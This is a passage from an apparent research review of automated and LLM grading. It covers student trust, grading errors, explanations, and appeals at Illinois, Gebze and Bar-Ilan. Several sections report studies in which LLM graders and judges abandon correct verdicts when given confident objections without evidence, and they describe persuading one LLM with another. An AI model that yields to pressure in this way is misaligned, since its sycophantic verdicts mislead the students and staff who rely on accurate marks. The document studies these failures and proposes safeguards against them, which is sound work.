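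These theories influenced how the students wrote. Half of the interviewees thought the grader preferred technical terms, so they wrote "concatenate" instead of "combine words". This probably did little harm, but technical terms weren't required, because the grader had learned from ordinary students' wording. Thirteen interviewees imitated the model answers or looked for patterns in what the grader accepted. Nine of them said they had learned how to turn common programming structures into plain English, a skill the course was meant to teach. Showing the model answers thus encouraged some students to learn, though it also led others to memorize, as described earlier.

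Fowler and colleagues noticed a group of students typing "garbage" into the homework, which had no penalty for wrong answers, just to make the system reveal the model answers. The staff responded with a filter that withheld the model answers if a submission had only one or two words or too many unfamiliar words. They also made the model answers harder to copy. The 2019 exam drew its questions from the fifth week's homework, so a student with a good collection of model answers would have been well prepared for it.

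Three of the 22 interviewees suspected that a meaningless list of keywords might pass, but none reported that anyone had gamed the grader successfully. Fifteen thought gaming it would take at least as much work as answering properly. Pupils using Edgenuity, where one keyword could earn full marks, concluded that gaming took less work, and both groups were right. Hsu and colleagues infer that the best way to prevent gaming is to make the grader hard to game.

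The interviews help explain why so many appeals failed. On average, students thought that only 55 percent of the answers the grader marked wrong were actually wrong, but the true figure was 94 percent. A student who believed that would expect an appeal to succeed almost half the time. Some students doubted themselves and didn't appeal. Others thought that some of their classmates appealed often, even without good reason. Hsu and colleagues recommend a private channel for appeals, which would at least keep failed complaints from convincing the rest of the class that the grader is worse than it is.

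Students who thought the grader often rejected right answers were more likely to call it unfair and to be dissatisfied with its use on exams. But when Azad and colleagues asked students after the 2019 exam how reliable the grading was for each type of question, the ratings were unrelated to whether the grader had misgraded the student's own answer. The ratings were weakly related to how well the student had done, even for multiple-choice questions, which the software does not misgrade.

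### Why undeserved credit stays hidden

Hsu and colleagues report that the Illinois staff never took back points the grader had awarded, so students could report undeserved credit without losing it, though they had nothing to gain by doing so. But students seldom notice such errors, as described earlier, and Li and colleagues show in detail why.

In their survey, the typical student looked at the feedback for 14 seconds after a right answer was marked wrong, but for only 7 seconds after a wrong answer was marked right. Haste was only part of the reason students missed undeserved credit. Among students who spent equally long on the feedback, those whom the software had marked right were still much less likely to recognize that their answers were wrong. Many read the model answers and called their own "similar" because the two had words in common. The researchers estimate that stronger students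 in the survey had an 18 percent chance of detecting undeserved credit, against 28 percent for weaker students, perhaps because the stronger students were more confident in their answers.

Students were less likely to correct a mistake later if it had been marked right. Everyone in the experiment later answered a slightly changed version of each question. Survey participants had an estimated 37 percent chance of getting the new version right if their wrong answer had been marked wrong, but 16 percent if it had been marked right. Most of those who failed after being marked right had repeated their mistake or made it worse. Interviewees showed a smaller drop, from 40 to 29 percent.

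Rejecting a right answer also did harm in the survey, where the chance of success on the new version fell from 67 to 36 percent. It made no clear difference in the interviews, perhaps because interviewees had to explain their reasoning aloud. Students whose right answers were rejected rarely lost their understanding of the code, but they tended to reword a good answer until it was too vague. One interviewee decided that the phrase "from list x" must have been the problem, left it out next time, and lost the mark because the course required that detail.

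Younger pupils responded to the two errors even more unequally. In *Potential Pitfalls of False Positives*, Dey, Gnesdilow and colleagues studied eighth-graders who wrote essays about roller coasters and received a chart of the scientific ideas that the software had or hadn't found. In a sample of 60 pupils, the software missed an idea that was present 24 times, and pupils revised that part of the essay in 22 of those cases. It credited an idea that was absent 67 times, and pupils worked on that idea in only 15 of those cases. The pupils who made the 22 revisions probably believed the software and tried to add something they had already written, although they knew it could be wrong. They had no mark to protect and no easy way to object, so they followed the feedback.

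Institutions have their own reasons to prefer grading errors that favor students, since nobody complains about them. *Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading* (2026) compares two settings of a grader for handwritten answers on 61 exams. One setting lowered 12 students' grades and raised none, while the other, which the designers chose, lowered three and raised four. They labeled the three lowered grades "complaint-relevant" and the four raised ones "no complaint". Protecting students from undeserved losses is a good reason for the choice, and the second setting also got more grades right. But a school that judges a grader by the number of complaints would prefer a lenient one even if it were less accurate.

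Staff who checked an AI-graded chemistry exam found that the AI had given full marks to an equation whose electric charges didn't balance. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that students usually don't complain about points they didn't earn, so the error would have gone undetected without the check. At Illinois, the 96 or so students who got credit without a right answer would also have gone undetected if the researchers hadn't marked every answer by hand, including those the grader had accepted.

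## Explaining the grader to students: two controlled trials and one pupil's appeal

Explaining the grader to Illinois students may have led them to overestimate its errors slightly less. By autumn 2021 the instructor was discussing the grader in several lectures, showing real student errors and having the class grade sample answers. In Li and colleagues' interviews that semester, volunteers guessed on average that it marked 37 percent of right answers wrong; in their survey, the average guess was 29 percent. Both guesses were still far too high, but lower than the 48 percent Hsu and colleagues found in spring 2020. Different students took part in the two studies, so the lectures may not be the reason.

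Controlled trials can isolate the effect of an explanation, but so far they have mostly measured trust. A student can trust a grader more without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

### Trust after a disappointing grade

A real dispute inspired the experiment in *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016). Students in a large university class discovered that some teaching assistants marked more harshly than others. The instructor calmed them by promising a statistical correction, but upset them again by announcing both the original and the corrected grades.

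Kizilcec tested whether the same thing would happen in an online course on Coursera, where learners marked each other's essays and needed the marks for a certificate. Software adjusted the marks for harsh, generous and careless graders. In outline, such software assumes that

$$z_{ij} = s_i + b_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the mark that peer $j$ gives essay $i$, $s_i$ is the mark the essay deserves, $b_j$ is the peer's usual harshness or generosity, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random error, which is larger for careless graders. The software alternates between estimating the deserved marks and estimating the graders' habits until the numbers settle. If a peer who usually marks two points too low gives an essay 6, the software treats that as roughly an 8.

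Every learner received an adjusted grade and was randomly assigned to see one of three amounts of information about it. The first group saw only the grade and a sentence that described it, not quite accurately, as the grade from their peers. The second group also read that a statistical procedure had corrected the grade for "easy/harsh graders" and for graders' accuracy. The third group read the same explanation and saw each peer's original mark and how the software had adjusted it.

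The learners then rated how well they understood the calculation, how fair and accurate the grading was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. Learners had also graded their own essays, and Kizilcec counted a grade as lower than expected if it was more than two points below the one the learner had given.

| What learners saw | Trust, grade lower than expected | Trust, grade about as expected |
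|---|---|---|
| Grade only (39 learners) | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and procedure (34) | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, procedure and peers' marks (30) | 2.77 | 3.89 |

A disappointing grade reduced trust by about one standard deviation in the group that saw only the grade (d = 1.01) and in the group that saw everything (d = 1.08), but it made no difference in the group that read only about the procedure. The effect of disappointment differed between groups by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.035), but the amount of information had no clear effect on trust across all learners (p = 0.42).

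According to Kizilcec, people who get the grade they expected hardly read the explanation that comes with it, while disappointed people look for a reason. A procedure that seems fair gives them one, and people often accept a bad result if they think the procedure was fair. Seeing the peers' marks may then have turned their attention back to the result, or confused them. Learners who saw the marks did say they understood the calculation less well than those who read only about the procedure, but Kizilcec notes that some may have blamed a lack of understanding to protect their self-esteem.

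The experiment included 103 people, but the published statistics imply that only about 21 in the grade-only group and 14 in the full-information group got a lower grade than they expected. Compared with the grade-only group, disappointed learners who read about the procedure trusted the system 0.70 points more and satisfied learners trusted it 0.48 points less, and both changes helped close the gap in trust between them. If about half of the middle group was disappointed, the p-values for these two differences would be roughly 0.07 and 0.11, so either could be due to chance. A clear explanation could also raise the trust score just by improving learners' answers to the questions about understanding, without convincing anyone that the grade was fair.

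Only the learners who saw their peers' marks had anything to check. A learner who saw marks of 9, 9 and 2 could reasonably doubt that the third peer had read the essay properly, and Kizilcec's scale would record that doubt as a loss of trust.

### Telling students how accurate the grader is

Orgill and colleagues tested the effect of explaining an LLM grader to students. Near the end of a semester, students in an introductory programming course explained code in a short exercise for a little extra credit, and GPT-4 graded their explanations and gave written feedback. A control group of 74 knew only that an AI was grading them. The other 81 read a statement about the grader and answered quiz questions on it. According to the statement, experienced staff had checked the grader on real student answers, it graded answers on their overall meaning rather than on keywords, and it was about as accurate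 as human graders but occasionally wrong.

Each exercise also showed the grader's past accuracy on that question and the number of answers used to calculate it. The researchers aimed for more than 80 percent accuracy on at least 20 answers. Twenty answers is a small sample, since a grader that gets 16 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 58 to 92 percent.

Students then rated their agreement with a series of statements from −2 to 2. The table shows five of the nine comparisons.

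| Statement | Told about the grader | Not told | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grading was accurate | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| The feedback helped me improve my explanations | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| I am satisfied with the grader overall | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| I would like it to grade my exams | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| I would rather wait a week for human feedback | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.98 |

Only perceived accuracy differed significantly, by about a third of a standard deviation, with an unrounded p-value of 0.027. If the explanation had no effect and the nine comparisons were independent, at least one p-value that low would turn up by chance about 22 percent of the time. The result is more believable than that suggests, because the explanation was mainly about accuracy. But students who had just read that the grader was accurate may have repeated it in the survey.

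The statement also advised students to reword any answer that the grader rejected, and to change it more substantially if that didn't work. The control group got no such advice, so the trial didn't test the effect of information alone. A student who reworded an answer and then got credit might have thought better of the grader for that reason. The advice is useful to someone whose right answer the grader has rejected, but it also encourages others to keep guessing, as the extra attempts on the 2019 Illinois exam did.

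Some students may have found the advice frustrating. When the researchers asked about negative experiences, six of the 53 informed students who responded described what the researchers labeled a "bad feedback loop", compared with one of 44 in the control group. Perhaps they kept rewording and failing, but six is a small number of students.

Thinking the software was more accurate didn't make students more willing to let it grade their exams. Orgill and colleagues suggest that both groups were already comfortable with software grading because they could appeal to course staff, who also checked the usual grader's decisions on exams. If so, the right to a human review did more than the explanation to make students accept the software.

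### What other experiments found

In *The Effects of Explanations in Automated Essay Scoring Systems on Student Trust and Motivation*, Conijn, Kahr and Snijders (2023) tested two kinds of explanation for an essay grader, a general description of how it worked and a statement of its accuracy. Neither changed students' trust or motivation. These depended more on the grade, and especially on how far it was from the students' own estimate. This agrees with Kizilcec about the effect of disappointment but gives less reason to expect that describing the procedure will counter it.

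Other results are more favorable. *The Effects of SHAP Mechanism Disclosure on Trust in LLM Scoring*, a 2026 conference paper, found that explaining how SHAP works increased trust. SHAP is a method that divides a score among the features that contributed to it. *Explain AI-Based Essay Scorings without XAI* (Hartmann and Hobert, 2023) reports an experiment with 245 students at a German university. Simple visual displays made essay scores easier to understand, even with little other information. Adding technical details about the AI to the visuals could overload students, which fits the confusion that Kizilcec suspected.

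The explanations differed so much that it is hard to draw a general rule from these results. A university that publishes a description of its grader shouldn't expect it to help students much if they are unhappy with their marks. That isn't a reason to withhold the description, since students may need the information even if it doesn't make them feel better.

### Fewer appeals or better ones

An explanation can make students less likely to appeal in general, or it can help them tell when they have a case. Suppose a share $\pi$ of rejected answers were actually right. Of the students who wrote them, a share $h$ appeal, and of the students whose answers were wrong, a share $f$ appeal. The share of appeals that are justified is then

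$$\frac{\pi h}{\pi h+(1-\pi)f}$$

If greater trust halves both $h$ and $f$, this share stays the same, but the institution receives half as many complaints and corrects half as many mistakes. An explanation improves the appeals only if it raises $h$ relative to $f$.

The table applies this to 1,000 rejected answers, of which 60 were right, as at Illinois. The top row uses the rates, 53 and 23 percent, at which students reported mistakes in Li and colleagues' survey. The bottom row assumes, for illustration, that a specific reason raises the first rate to 80 percent and lowers the second to 10 percent.

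| | Justified appeals | Unjustified appeals | Share justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey rates | 32 | 216 | 13% |
| Greater trust halves both rates | 16 | 108 | 13% |
| A specific reason helps students judge | 48 | 94 | 34% |

No published trial seems to have measured whether explanations change these rates. Li and colleagues planted grading errors but showed everyone model answers. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of automated loan decisions, found that an explanation and a chance to appeal each made the system seem fairer, but it measured opinions, not appeals. The registered experiment *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* has a more useful design, though its participants are teachers. Some see a grade suggested by AI, and others see the same grade with the rubric and a short rationale. Some grades are deliberately wrong, to test whether the rationale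 helps teachers reject those or just makes them accept more grades. A student version could count justified and unjustified appeals in the same way.

The number of appeals in an ordinary course is hard to interpret by itself. Students in the course that Hajizada and colleagues studied received feedback linked to each grading criterion and made no regrade requests on four AI-assisted assessments. In a survey afterward, they rated their comfort with requesting a regrade at 4.0 out of 5, so fear probably wasn't the main reason they made none. But an instructor had reviewed every mark, and there were only 24 students. Even if each student had a one-in-ten chance of making a request, there would be an 8 percent chance of getting none.

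Survey answers about trust are also a poor guide to what people do. In the experiment with Greek teachers, an AI label made reviewers less likely to fully correct an overly harsh mark, even though the teachers said they distrusted AI (Dolan, 2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*). Distrust may work differently for pupils. In EdSurge's *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, a teacher describes being surprised that pupils would challenge the AI far more readily than they would challenge a teacher. Some of them were right, usually because a screenshot had cut off part of their work or the writing was too faint for the software to read. These pupils might not have spoken up if they had been persuaded that the software was as reliable as their teacher.

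### "At least one" and "only one"

In March 2026 Liam Roselle, a senior at Amity Regional High School in Woodbridge, Connecticut, described a successful appeal in an opinion article for CT Mirror, a local news site. An AI tool had given Roselle one point out of three on each of two questions in a psychology assignment. According to its feedback, the work lacked specific evidence, although Roselle had cited several studies.

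The question asked for "at least one piece of specific and relevant evidence". Roselle concluded that the software had treated "at least one" as "only one" and deducted points for the extra studies. Roselle emailed the teacher three paragraphs quoting the question and explaining the mistake. The teacher agreed and awarded the point, adding that both AI tools and people can make mistakes.

The feedback exposed the error because Roselle could check its claim that evidence was missing and find the evidence on the page. Roselle's theory about "only one" was an inference, and the software may have gone wrong in some other way, but the appeal would have been just as strong if Roselle had pointed only to the studies. A statement about the grader's overall accuracy would not have helped, since it would only have suggested that the mark was probably right.

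Roselle also objects to how much work the appeal took, since recovering a point on a homework assignment required a formal argument about the meaning of "at least". The teacher praised the tool's dispute button for encouraging dialogue, while Roselle wondered how many pupils had seen the same error and accepted the score. This is one case, told by a pupil campaigning against AI grading at the school, so it can't show how many did.

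Researchers who study automated decisions distinguish between contesting a decision and recourse, which is advice on how to get a better decision next time. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as information that someone can use "as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked". Recourse doesn't have to identify any mistake. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) finds that several popular explanation methods are of limited use for contesting decisions.

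One of these methods is the counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led to a different result. A student who reads "With a second example, this answer would have received full marks" learns what to do next time, but the explanation is not evidence that the mark was wrong. Occasionally, though, a counterfactual can expose an error. If Roselle's theory is right, an accurate one would have been "With only one study, this answer would have received full marks," and anyone who compared that with the question would have seen the problem.

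### When the stated reason is wrong or incomplete

Roselle's appeal would have worked even if the feedback had nothing to do with how the software reached the mark. Teachers can misstate their reasons too. Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026), in *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, point out that students and instructors assume an explanation reflects how the score came about. Even when that assumption is wrong, a student can test the explanation against the answer. But a convincing explanation unrelated to the scoring may make a wrong mark look right.

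Claims about missing material are the easiest to test, and LLMs seem to make them more reliably than other claims. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) examined LLM feedback in an undergraduate software engineering course and found it more dependable on omissions than on misunderstandings. The LLMs detected misconceptions only 5 to 7 percent of the time, much less often than the instructors did. A student with a misconception may therefore get feedback that doesn't explain why the answer is wrong, and may make an unsuccessful appeal as a result. Better feedback would prevent some of these appeals without discouraging justified ones.

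Feedback can also contain mistakes. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) analyzed 2,389 pieces of LLM feedback on a mock statistics exam taken by 70 students. The LLM had the correct answers, but 167 pieces of feedback (7 percent) contained an error, an average of more than two per student. The researchers counted anything that might confuse or mislead a student as an error, and many of the errors were easy to recognize.

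Weak students will have the most trouble recognizing the others. One of the Illinois interviewees wrote only wrong answers, admitted not knowing enough to tell whether the grader was right, and agreed with it by default. Even a clear and accurate reason is of little use in an appeal if the student can't judge it, so these students depend on someone else to check the mark.

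## The Gebze course: appeals decided by a language model

In autumn 2024, a second-year object-oriented programming course at Gebze Technical University in Turkey used an LLM-based system called AI-PAT to grade nine quizzes, a midterm and a final exam. The same system then reviewed students' appeals and changed the mark in 137 of 185, or 74 percent. At Illinois, where people regraded the answers, only four of 69 appeals were justified.

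Aytutuldu, Yol and Akgul (2025), in *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education*, take the changes as a sign of errors in AI-PAT's first marks. Some of those marks were surely wrong, but an LLM may also raise a mark just because a student objects confidently. The published results can't show how often that happened.

### One answer from paper to appeal

A midterm question showed students a line of C++ and asked what was wrong with it:

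`MyClass(const MyClass o);`

The line declares a copy constructor, the code a program runs to copy an object. As written, the constructor needs its own copy of the object before it can start, so each copy requires another first, without end. Adding an ampersand after the second "MyClass" fixes this because the constructor then works from the original object.

Students wrote their answers by hand in an exam hall. Staff scanned and encrypted the papers and gave each student a password to open their own. The students then typed their answers into an online form. Aytutuldu and colleagues didn't use ordinary handwriting recognition because it often misreads symbols, and a single symbol can decide the mark in a programming exam like this one.

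Students could improve their old answers while typing them up, so a script called ExamVerifier had an LLM compare each scan with the typed copy and flag any mismatch for review. Students who had altered an answer on purpose faced a penalty. Spotting a difference is easier than transcribing a whole page, but a model can easily overlook an added ampersand, especially if it has seen the correct version of the line many times. Aytutuldu and colleagues do not report how many alterations the script caught or how often it flagged innocent typing errors.

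For grading, AI-PAT sent an LLM the question, the typed answer, a rubric, and a list of common mistakes with possible penalties. It prompted the LLM to act as a teaching assistant and give feedback along with the mark. An LLM had also written this question's rubric, which offered three points for identifying the problem, three for explaining the endless copying, and two for the correct syntax.

Suppose a student answered, "This won't compile. The parameter has to be a reference, const MyClass&." That is right, because C++ compilers reject the line. But three of the rubric's eight points are for explaining how the endless copying leads to a "stack overflow", a crash that can't happen in a program that never compiles, so the student might get five.

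The student could object through another online form. AI-PAT then gave the LLM the question, the rubric, the answer, the first evaluation and the objection, and the student received the LLM's reply. In this case the LLM would have had to go against the rubric to accept the objection. Aytutuldu and colleagues say the review took place "with the help of" LLMs, so staff may have looked at the results, but the paper describes no separate decision by a person.

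### What the changed marks could mean

The table shows marks out of 100 before and after appeal. The published results do not include the number of appeals for each type of exam, but this split reproduces the overall averages.

| | Appeals | Mean before | Mean after | Average rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quizzes | 138 | 18.73 | 33.57 | 14.84 |
| Midterm | 20 | 28.32 | 34.02 | 5.70 |
| Final | 27 | 31.24 | 38.72 | 7.48 |
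| All | 185 | 21.59 | 34.37 | 12.78 |

Among only the marks that changed, 137 in all, the average rise was about 17 points. Quiz marks rose most, probably because each quiz had a single question, so one changed judgment could move the whole mark. The smaller rises on the other exams don't show that AI-PAT graded them more accurately, since a rise of 7.48 points is about half the marks for a 15-point question, such as one of the coding questions on the final.

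Many of the complaints sound plausible. Students objected to zeros for partly correct answers and to penalties for small logic flaws or for mixing up C++ and Java syntax. Other LLM graders have been too harsh in similar ways. Habibullah and colleagues traced the damage from their "strict grader" preamble to its two sentences about withholding credit rather than its tone. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed on the quality of 87 percent of solutions, but the LLM agreed with the graduates on only 67 percent. It often treated a real mistake as more serious than the assistants did. It also took off marks for missing steps that the course allowed students to skip.

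Some of the rise would have happened without any argument from the student. Students are more likely to appeal a grade that was low by chance, and a second grading of the same work tends to be higher. Marks also depended on the model. On the 73 final exams, Gemini 2.0 Pro gave an average of 43.59 and GPT-4o gave 36.11. That gap of 7.48 points happens to equal the average rise after appeals on the final.

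Aytutuldu and colleagues report no human verdict on the appealed answers, though one would help. They did have two people each mark a coding question from 30 final exams twice. One marker's averages were 6.8 and 7.1 out of 15, and the other's were 9.0 and 8.8. Each was fairly consistent, but they disagreed enough that a single person's verdict wouldn't settle whether an appeal deserved to succeed.

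The 74 percent can't settle it either. Suppose a share $m$ of appeals deserve a higher mark, and the LLM raises a share $a$ of those and a share $b$ of the rest. The share of marks it changes is

$$c = m\,a + (1-m)\,b$$

If the LLM accepts every justified appeal and no others, then 74 percent of the appeals were justified. If it also accepts half of the unjustified ones, the figure falls to 48 percent. If it accepts 74 percent of all appeals regardless of merit, any share of them could have been justified.

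Although some appeals had succeeded, 43 of the 49 students who answered an end-of-semester survey opposed using AI-PAT again. None expressed confidence in its fairness or thought it better than human grading, though 22 said its feedback had helped them learn. About half the class didn't answer, and unhappy students may have been more likely to respond. Successful appeals may also have reduced trust, because they gave students good reason to think the first mark was wrong.

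### Objections without evidence

The published experiment closest to a grade appeal used scientific papers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, had GPT 5.1 and Gemini 2.5 score 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, from rejected papers to the most highly rated, on a scale of 0 to 10. They then answered the models' criticisms with a confident rebuttal that contained no new evidence. Scores rose for 81 percent of the papers (89 percent according to a figure caption in the same article) and fell for none. The experiment did not include a neutral request to reconsider for comparison, but random variation would have lowered some scores as well as raising others.

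Human reviewers seem to change their scores less often. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026) found that scores changed in 29.7 percent of reviews after the authors replied, and real authors often supply evidence. *ReviewerToo* (2025) reports that LLM reviewers did worse after reading rebuttals, possibly because they deferred too much to the rebuttals.

The average rise in the experiment by Wang and colleagues was 0.53 points out of 10, or about 5 points out of 100. That is close to the rises on the Gebze midterm and final but far below the rise on the quizzes. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but unsupported objections could plausibly account for much of the increase on the midterm and final.

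Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, separated the effect of an objection from the effect of asking again. They had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini choose the better of two chatbot answers to each of 100 prompts. A neutral request to reconsider changed none of the 200 verdicts. Messages arguing for the other answer reversed 49 percent, and those that claimed experts disagreed reversed 74 percent.

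Where human preferences were available, 64 percent of the reversals moved away from them. The models reversed wrong verdicts more often than right ones (54 percent against 45 percent), but most reversals were still for the worse because about two thirds of the verdicts had been right to begin with. If a model had applied those rates to the 69 appeals at Illinois, it would have changed about 31 marks, only two of which deserved it.

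In a second test, the message favored one of the two answers regardless of which one the model had chosen. The models reversed 19 percent of their verdicts but ended up no closer to the favored answer than after a neutral request. They seem to have reacted more to being challenged than to what the message said. The 49 percent figure is probably more relevant to appeals, because a student always argues against the mark.

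The form of an objection can matter more than its reasoning. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions and challenged each with a conflicting answer from another model. The challenge was correct whenever the model's first answer was wrong. The table gives averages across the models.

| How the model received the opposing answer | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
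|---|---|---|
| A bare statement such as "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% |
| Full reasoning, with a request to assess it | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| The answer alone, with a request to assess it | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| Both answers side by side, outside the conversation | 31.1% | 55.7% |

A blunt sentence with no argument was the most persuasive, though the same answer had little effect when the prompt presented it as something to assess. The side-by-side comparison was best at separating right from wrong. If the model at Gebze had responded to appeals as these models did to the blunt sentence, about 76 percent of appeals would have succeeded even if every first mark had been right. A 74 percent success rate is therefore possible without any grading errors, though the complaints make that unlikely.

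More recent models also change their verdicts when challenged. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as judges on tasks such as deciding whether a text was toxic or written by AI. Repeating the question or altering trivial details of the prompt changed 2 to 9 percent of verdicts, depending on the model. Scripted objections changed 25 to 71 percent, and an LLM that adapted its arguments over ten turns changed 62 to 91 percent. Most changes were for the worse, including 70 percent of those caused by the adaptive LLM. The researchers had picked hard cases. On the one task where they also tested ordinary cases, the rates for scripted objections were 5 to 13 percentage points lower, but the adaptive LLM succeeded about as often.

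The models differed a lot. On average, GPT-5 gave way to 32 percent of first scripted objections and Gemini 3.1 Pro to only 7 percent. The task also matters. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, had GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tutor simulated students who defended a misconception by citing their notes, using advanced jargon or pleading not to be told they were wrong. The tutors gave way in 14.1 percent of 4,529 replies, much lower than most of the rates for judges. This may be because the misconceptions contradicted standard textbook facts, whereas marks for partly correct answers leave more room for argument.

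Some figures for how often models yield are too high because they include useful corrections. *FIGS* (2026) re-examined an earlier test and found that it counted changes from a wrong answer to a right one as failures. Many of the other failures the test flagged were mistakes by the model that scored the replies. Dutta and Moharir, Kim and Khashabi, and *Jagged Judges* avoid the first problem by separating good changes from bad ones. The Gebze results don't allow this separation.

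### When AI writes the appeal

It is unknown whether Gebze's students used AI to write their objections, but university staff elsewhere are seeing appeals that look AI-written. *What happens when AI writes the appeal* (Boymal, 2025) describes a polite email to a colleague at an Australian university that defended a student's work in great detail on every criterion in the rubric. The email "felt optimised", though Boymal couldn't be sure that AI had written it. A published rubric makes such an email easy to produce, since a chatbot can claim that the work meets each criterion in turn.

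Dickinson (2026), in *OfS wants students to complain more. AI is about to oblige*, reports that complaints staff and student advisers in Britain say they are seeing more complaints, and that these are longer and cite more grounds. Dickinson calls this anecdote rather than evidence. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which reviews student complaints in England and Wales, received 4,234 of them in 2025, 17 percent more than the year before. But complaints had risen for nine years in a row, starting well before ChatGPT, and they cover much more than grades.

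Longer appeals take more work to answer and aren't necessarily clearer. The law firm CMS's *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints* advises organizations to identify and answer the core issues, since they often have no duty to answer every point. In Times Higher Education's *Students using AI to write financial aid appeals* (2026), American administrators complain that vague AI-written letters lead to more back-and-forth with families. Those appeals concern money, but a vague grade appeal would cause the same trouble.

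AI can also help students who have a good case but struggle to express it. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* (2026) tells public agencies that AI can help vulnerable people put a complaint into words. Its list of typical signs of AI writing includes formal language, long sentences and a rigid structure. A careful student writing in a second language might produce all of these without AI, so they are a poor reason to dismiss an appeal. Liam Roselle's three paragraphs about "at least one" would have been just as sound if a chatbot had written them, because the supposedly missing studies were on the page.

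Boymal recommends reminding staff that they may stand by their academic judgment when they receive a polished argument. That is sensible if they first check whether the argument is right. Boymal also suggests making feedback harder to "optimise" against, for instance by replacing "Lacks depth" with a question about which other perspective might challenge the student's argument. Students may learn more from the question, but they can't tell from it why their work lost marks, so an honest appeal would also be harder to write.

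### A second way to game the grader

An appeal doesn't change the answer, so if persuasion leads the LLM to raise the mark, the student gets a higher mark for work that is no better, as with gaming. The student doesn't have to prepare anything before the exam and can wait to see whether the mark is disappointing. Students at Gebze appealed by filling in a form and gained almost 13 points on average, and Aytutuldu and colleagues mention no fee or risk of losing marks. Students who didn't appeal may have had weaker cases, so they couldn't count on the same gain, but they apparently had little to lose by trying.

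Written feedback makes it easier for students to persuade the grader because they can see what their answers lacked. For example, a student who lost points for writing only "The parameter is wrong," without explaining the endless copying, could say in an appeal, "I meant that passing the object by value calls the copy constructor again." Gebze's form invited clarifications as well as objections, and an LLM that reads the answer and the appeal together may give credit for the explanation in the appeal.

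A related error occurred in a chat-based exam that an LLM graded during the conversation. According to *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), the LLM gave the top grade too often because it gave too much credit for points that students made only after detailed follow-up questions. When an LLM regraded the finished transcripts from scratch, the grades matched only 35 percent of the time. A further test with the original model showed that the grading method, not a change of model, caused the difference.

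Defenses against prompt injection are of limited use in appeals. A claim like "this deserves full marks" is suspicious in an exam answer but expected in an appeal. A guard model could still detect an order to ignore the rubric, but it couldn't reject an appeal merely for arguing for a higher mark.

Students can also have one LLM argue with another. *Jagged Judges* mentions this possibility for automated appeals against moderation decisions. In its ten-turn experiment, more than four times as many verdicts on a five-point scale had moved after the persuading LLM's tenth message as after its first. A grader that allowed unlimited replies might be swayed in the same way, which would give students with better models or more patience an advantage unrelated to their exam answers.

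Students who accept their marks are worse off under either explanation of the Gebze results. About 665 papers drew no appeal. If most of the 137 changes corrected real grading errors, many of those papers probably have similar errors. If the LLM instead mostly changed marks because students objected, classmates who appealed gained 17 points just by asking.

### Separating merit from persistence

One safeguard is to regrade the answer in a new session, without the first mark or the student's objection. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (Zhou, Wang and Li, 2026) studied 180 submissions to a graduate software engineering course and found that continuing the same conversation made LLMs' grades drift away from human ones. A new session avoids this drift and removes the pressure of the objection. But it would repeat any error in the rubric, such as the demand for a stack overflow,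 so someone still has to read the objection.

The appeal form can require students to quote the words in their answer that deserve credit and the part of the rubric they satisfy. Simple software can check that the quoted words are in the original answer, and the reviewer can disregard anything the student has added since. The form should also let students say that the rubric is wrong. Such a form would suit honest students, including those who use AI to phrase their objection, and leave less room for a long general defense.

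Dutta and Moharir suggest requiring the model to name a substantive error before it changes a verdict. This may not be enough by itself. After a reversal, the models in their experiment usually wrote a new justification that had little in common with the old one, so a model could probably invent an error to justify changing its verdict. A second model or a person should check the named error against the answer, without seeing the student's argument.

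Disagreement between models can help decide which appeals need a person. In *Jagged Judges*, the verdicts most likely to change under pressure were those on which the nine models had disagreed at the start. This disagreement predicted changes better than asking one model the same question repeatedly. A university could have two or three models regrade each appealed answer and send the ones they disagree about to staff. But models can all make the same mistake, so staff should also check some of the answers on which the models agree.

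People can decide every appeal, as they did at Bar-Ilan, but they may also give in to a confident student. None of the experiments on LLM judges tested human graders under the same pressure, so it is unclear how much more resistant people would be than LLMs.

Before a course relies on an LLM to decide appeals, staff can take answers whose marks two people agree on, submit confident objections to those marks, and count how often the LLM changes them. Aytutuldu and colleagues could run a similar test on their 185 appeals by having the LLM regrade each answer in three separate sessions: once from scratch, once after a neutral request to reconsider its first mark, and once with the student's objection. A mark that rises all three times was probably too low, but if it rises only with the objection, a person would have to read the appeal to judge whether the LLM responded to a good argument or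 a confident tone. They could also regrade a sample of the 665 other papers from scratch to estimate how many students had reason to appeal but didn't.

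## The Bar-Ilan course: transcripts on request and human appeals

In spring 2026, an AI system questioned 247 students in an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel about programs they had handed in. Teaching assistants decided appeals by reading the student's code and the exam transcript, whereas Gebze had let an LLM decide them. Students filed only 23 appeals, 13 of which concerned one mistake that the software had repeated in 148 reviews.

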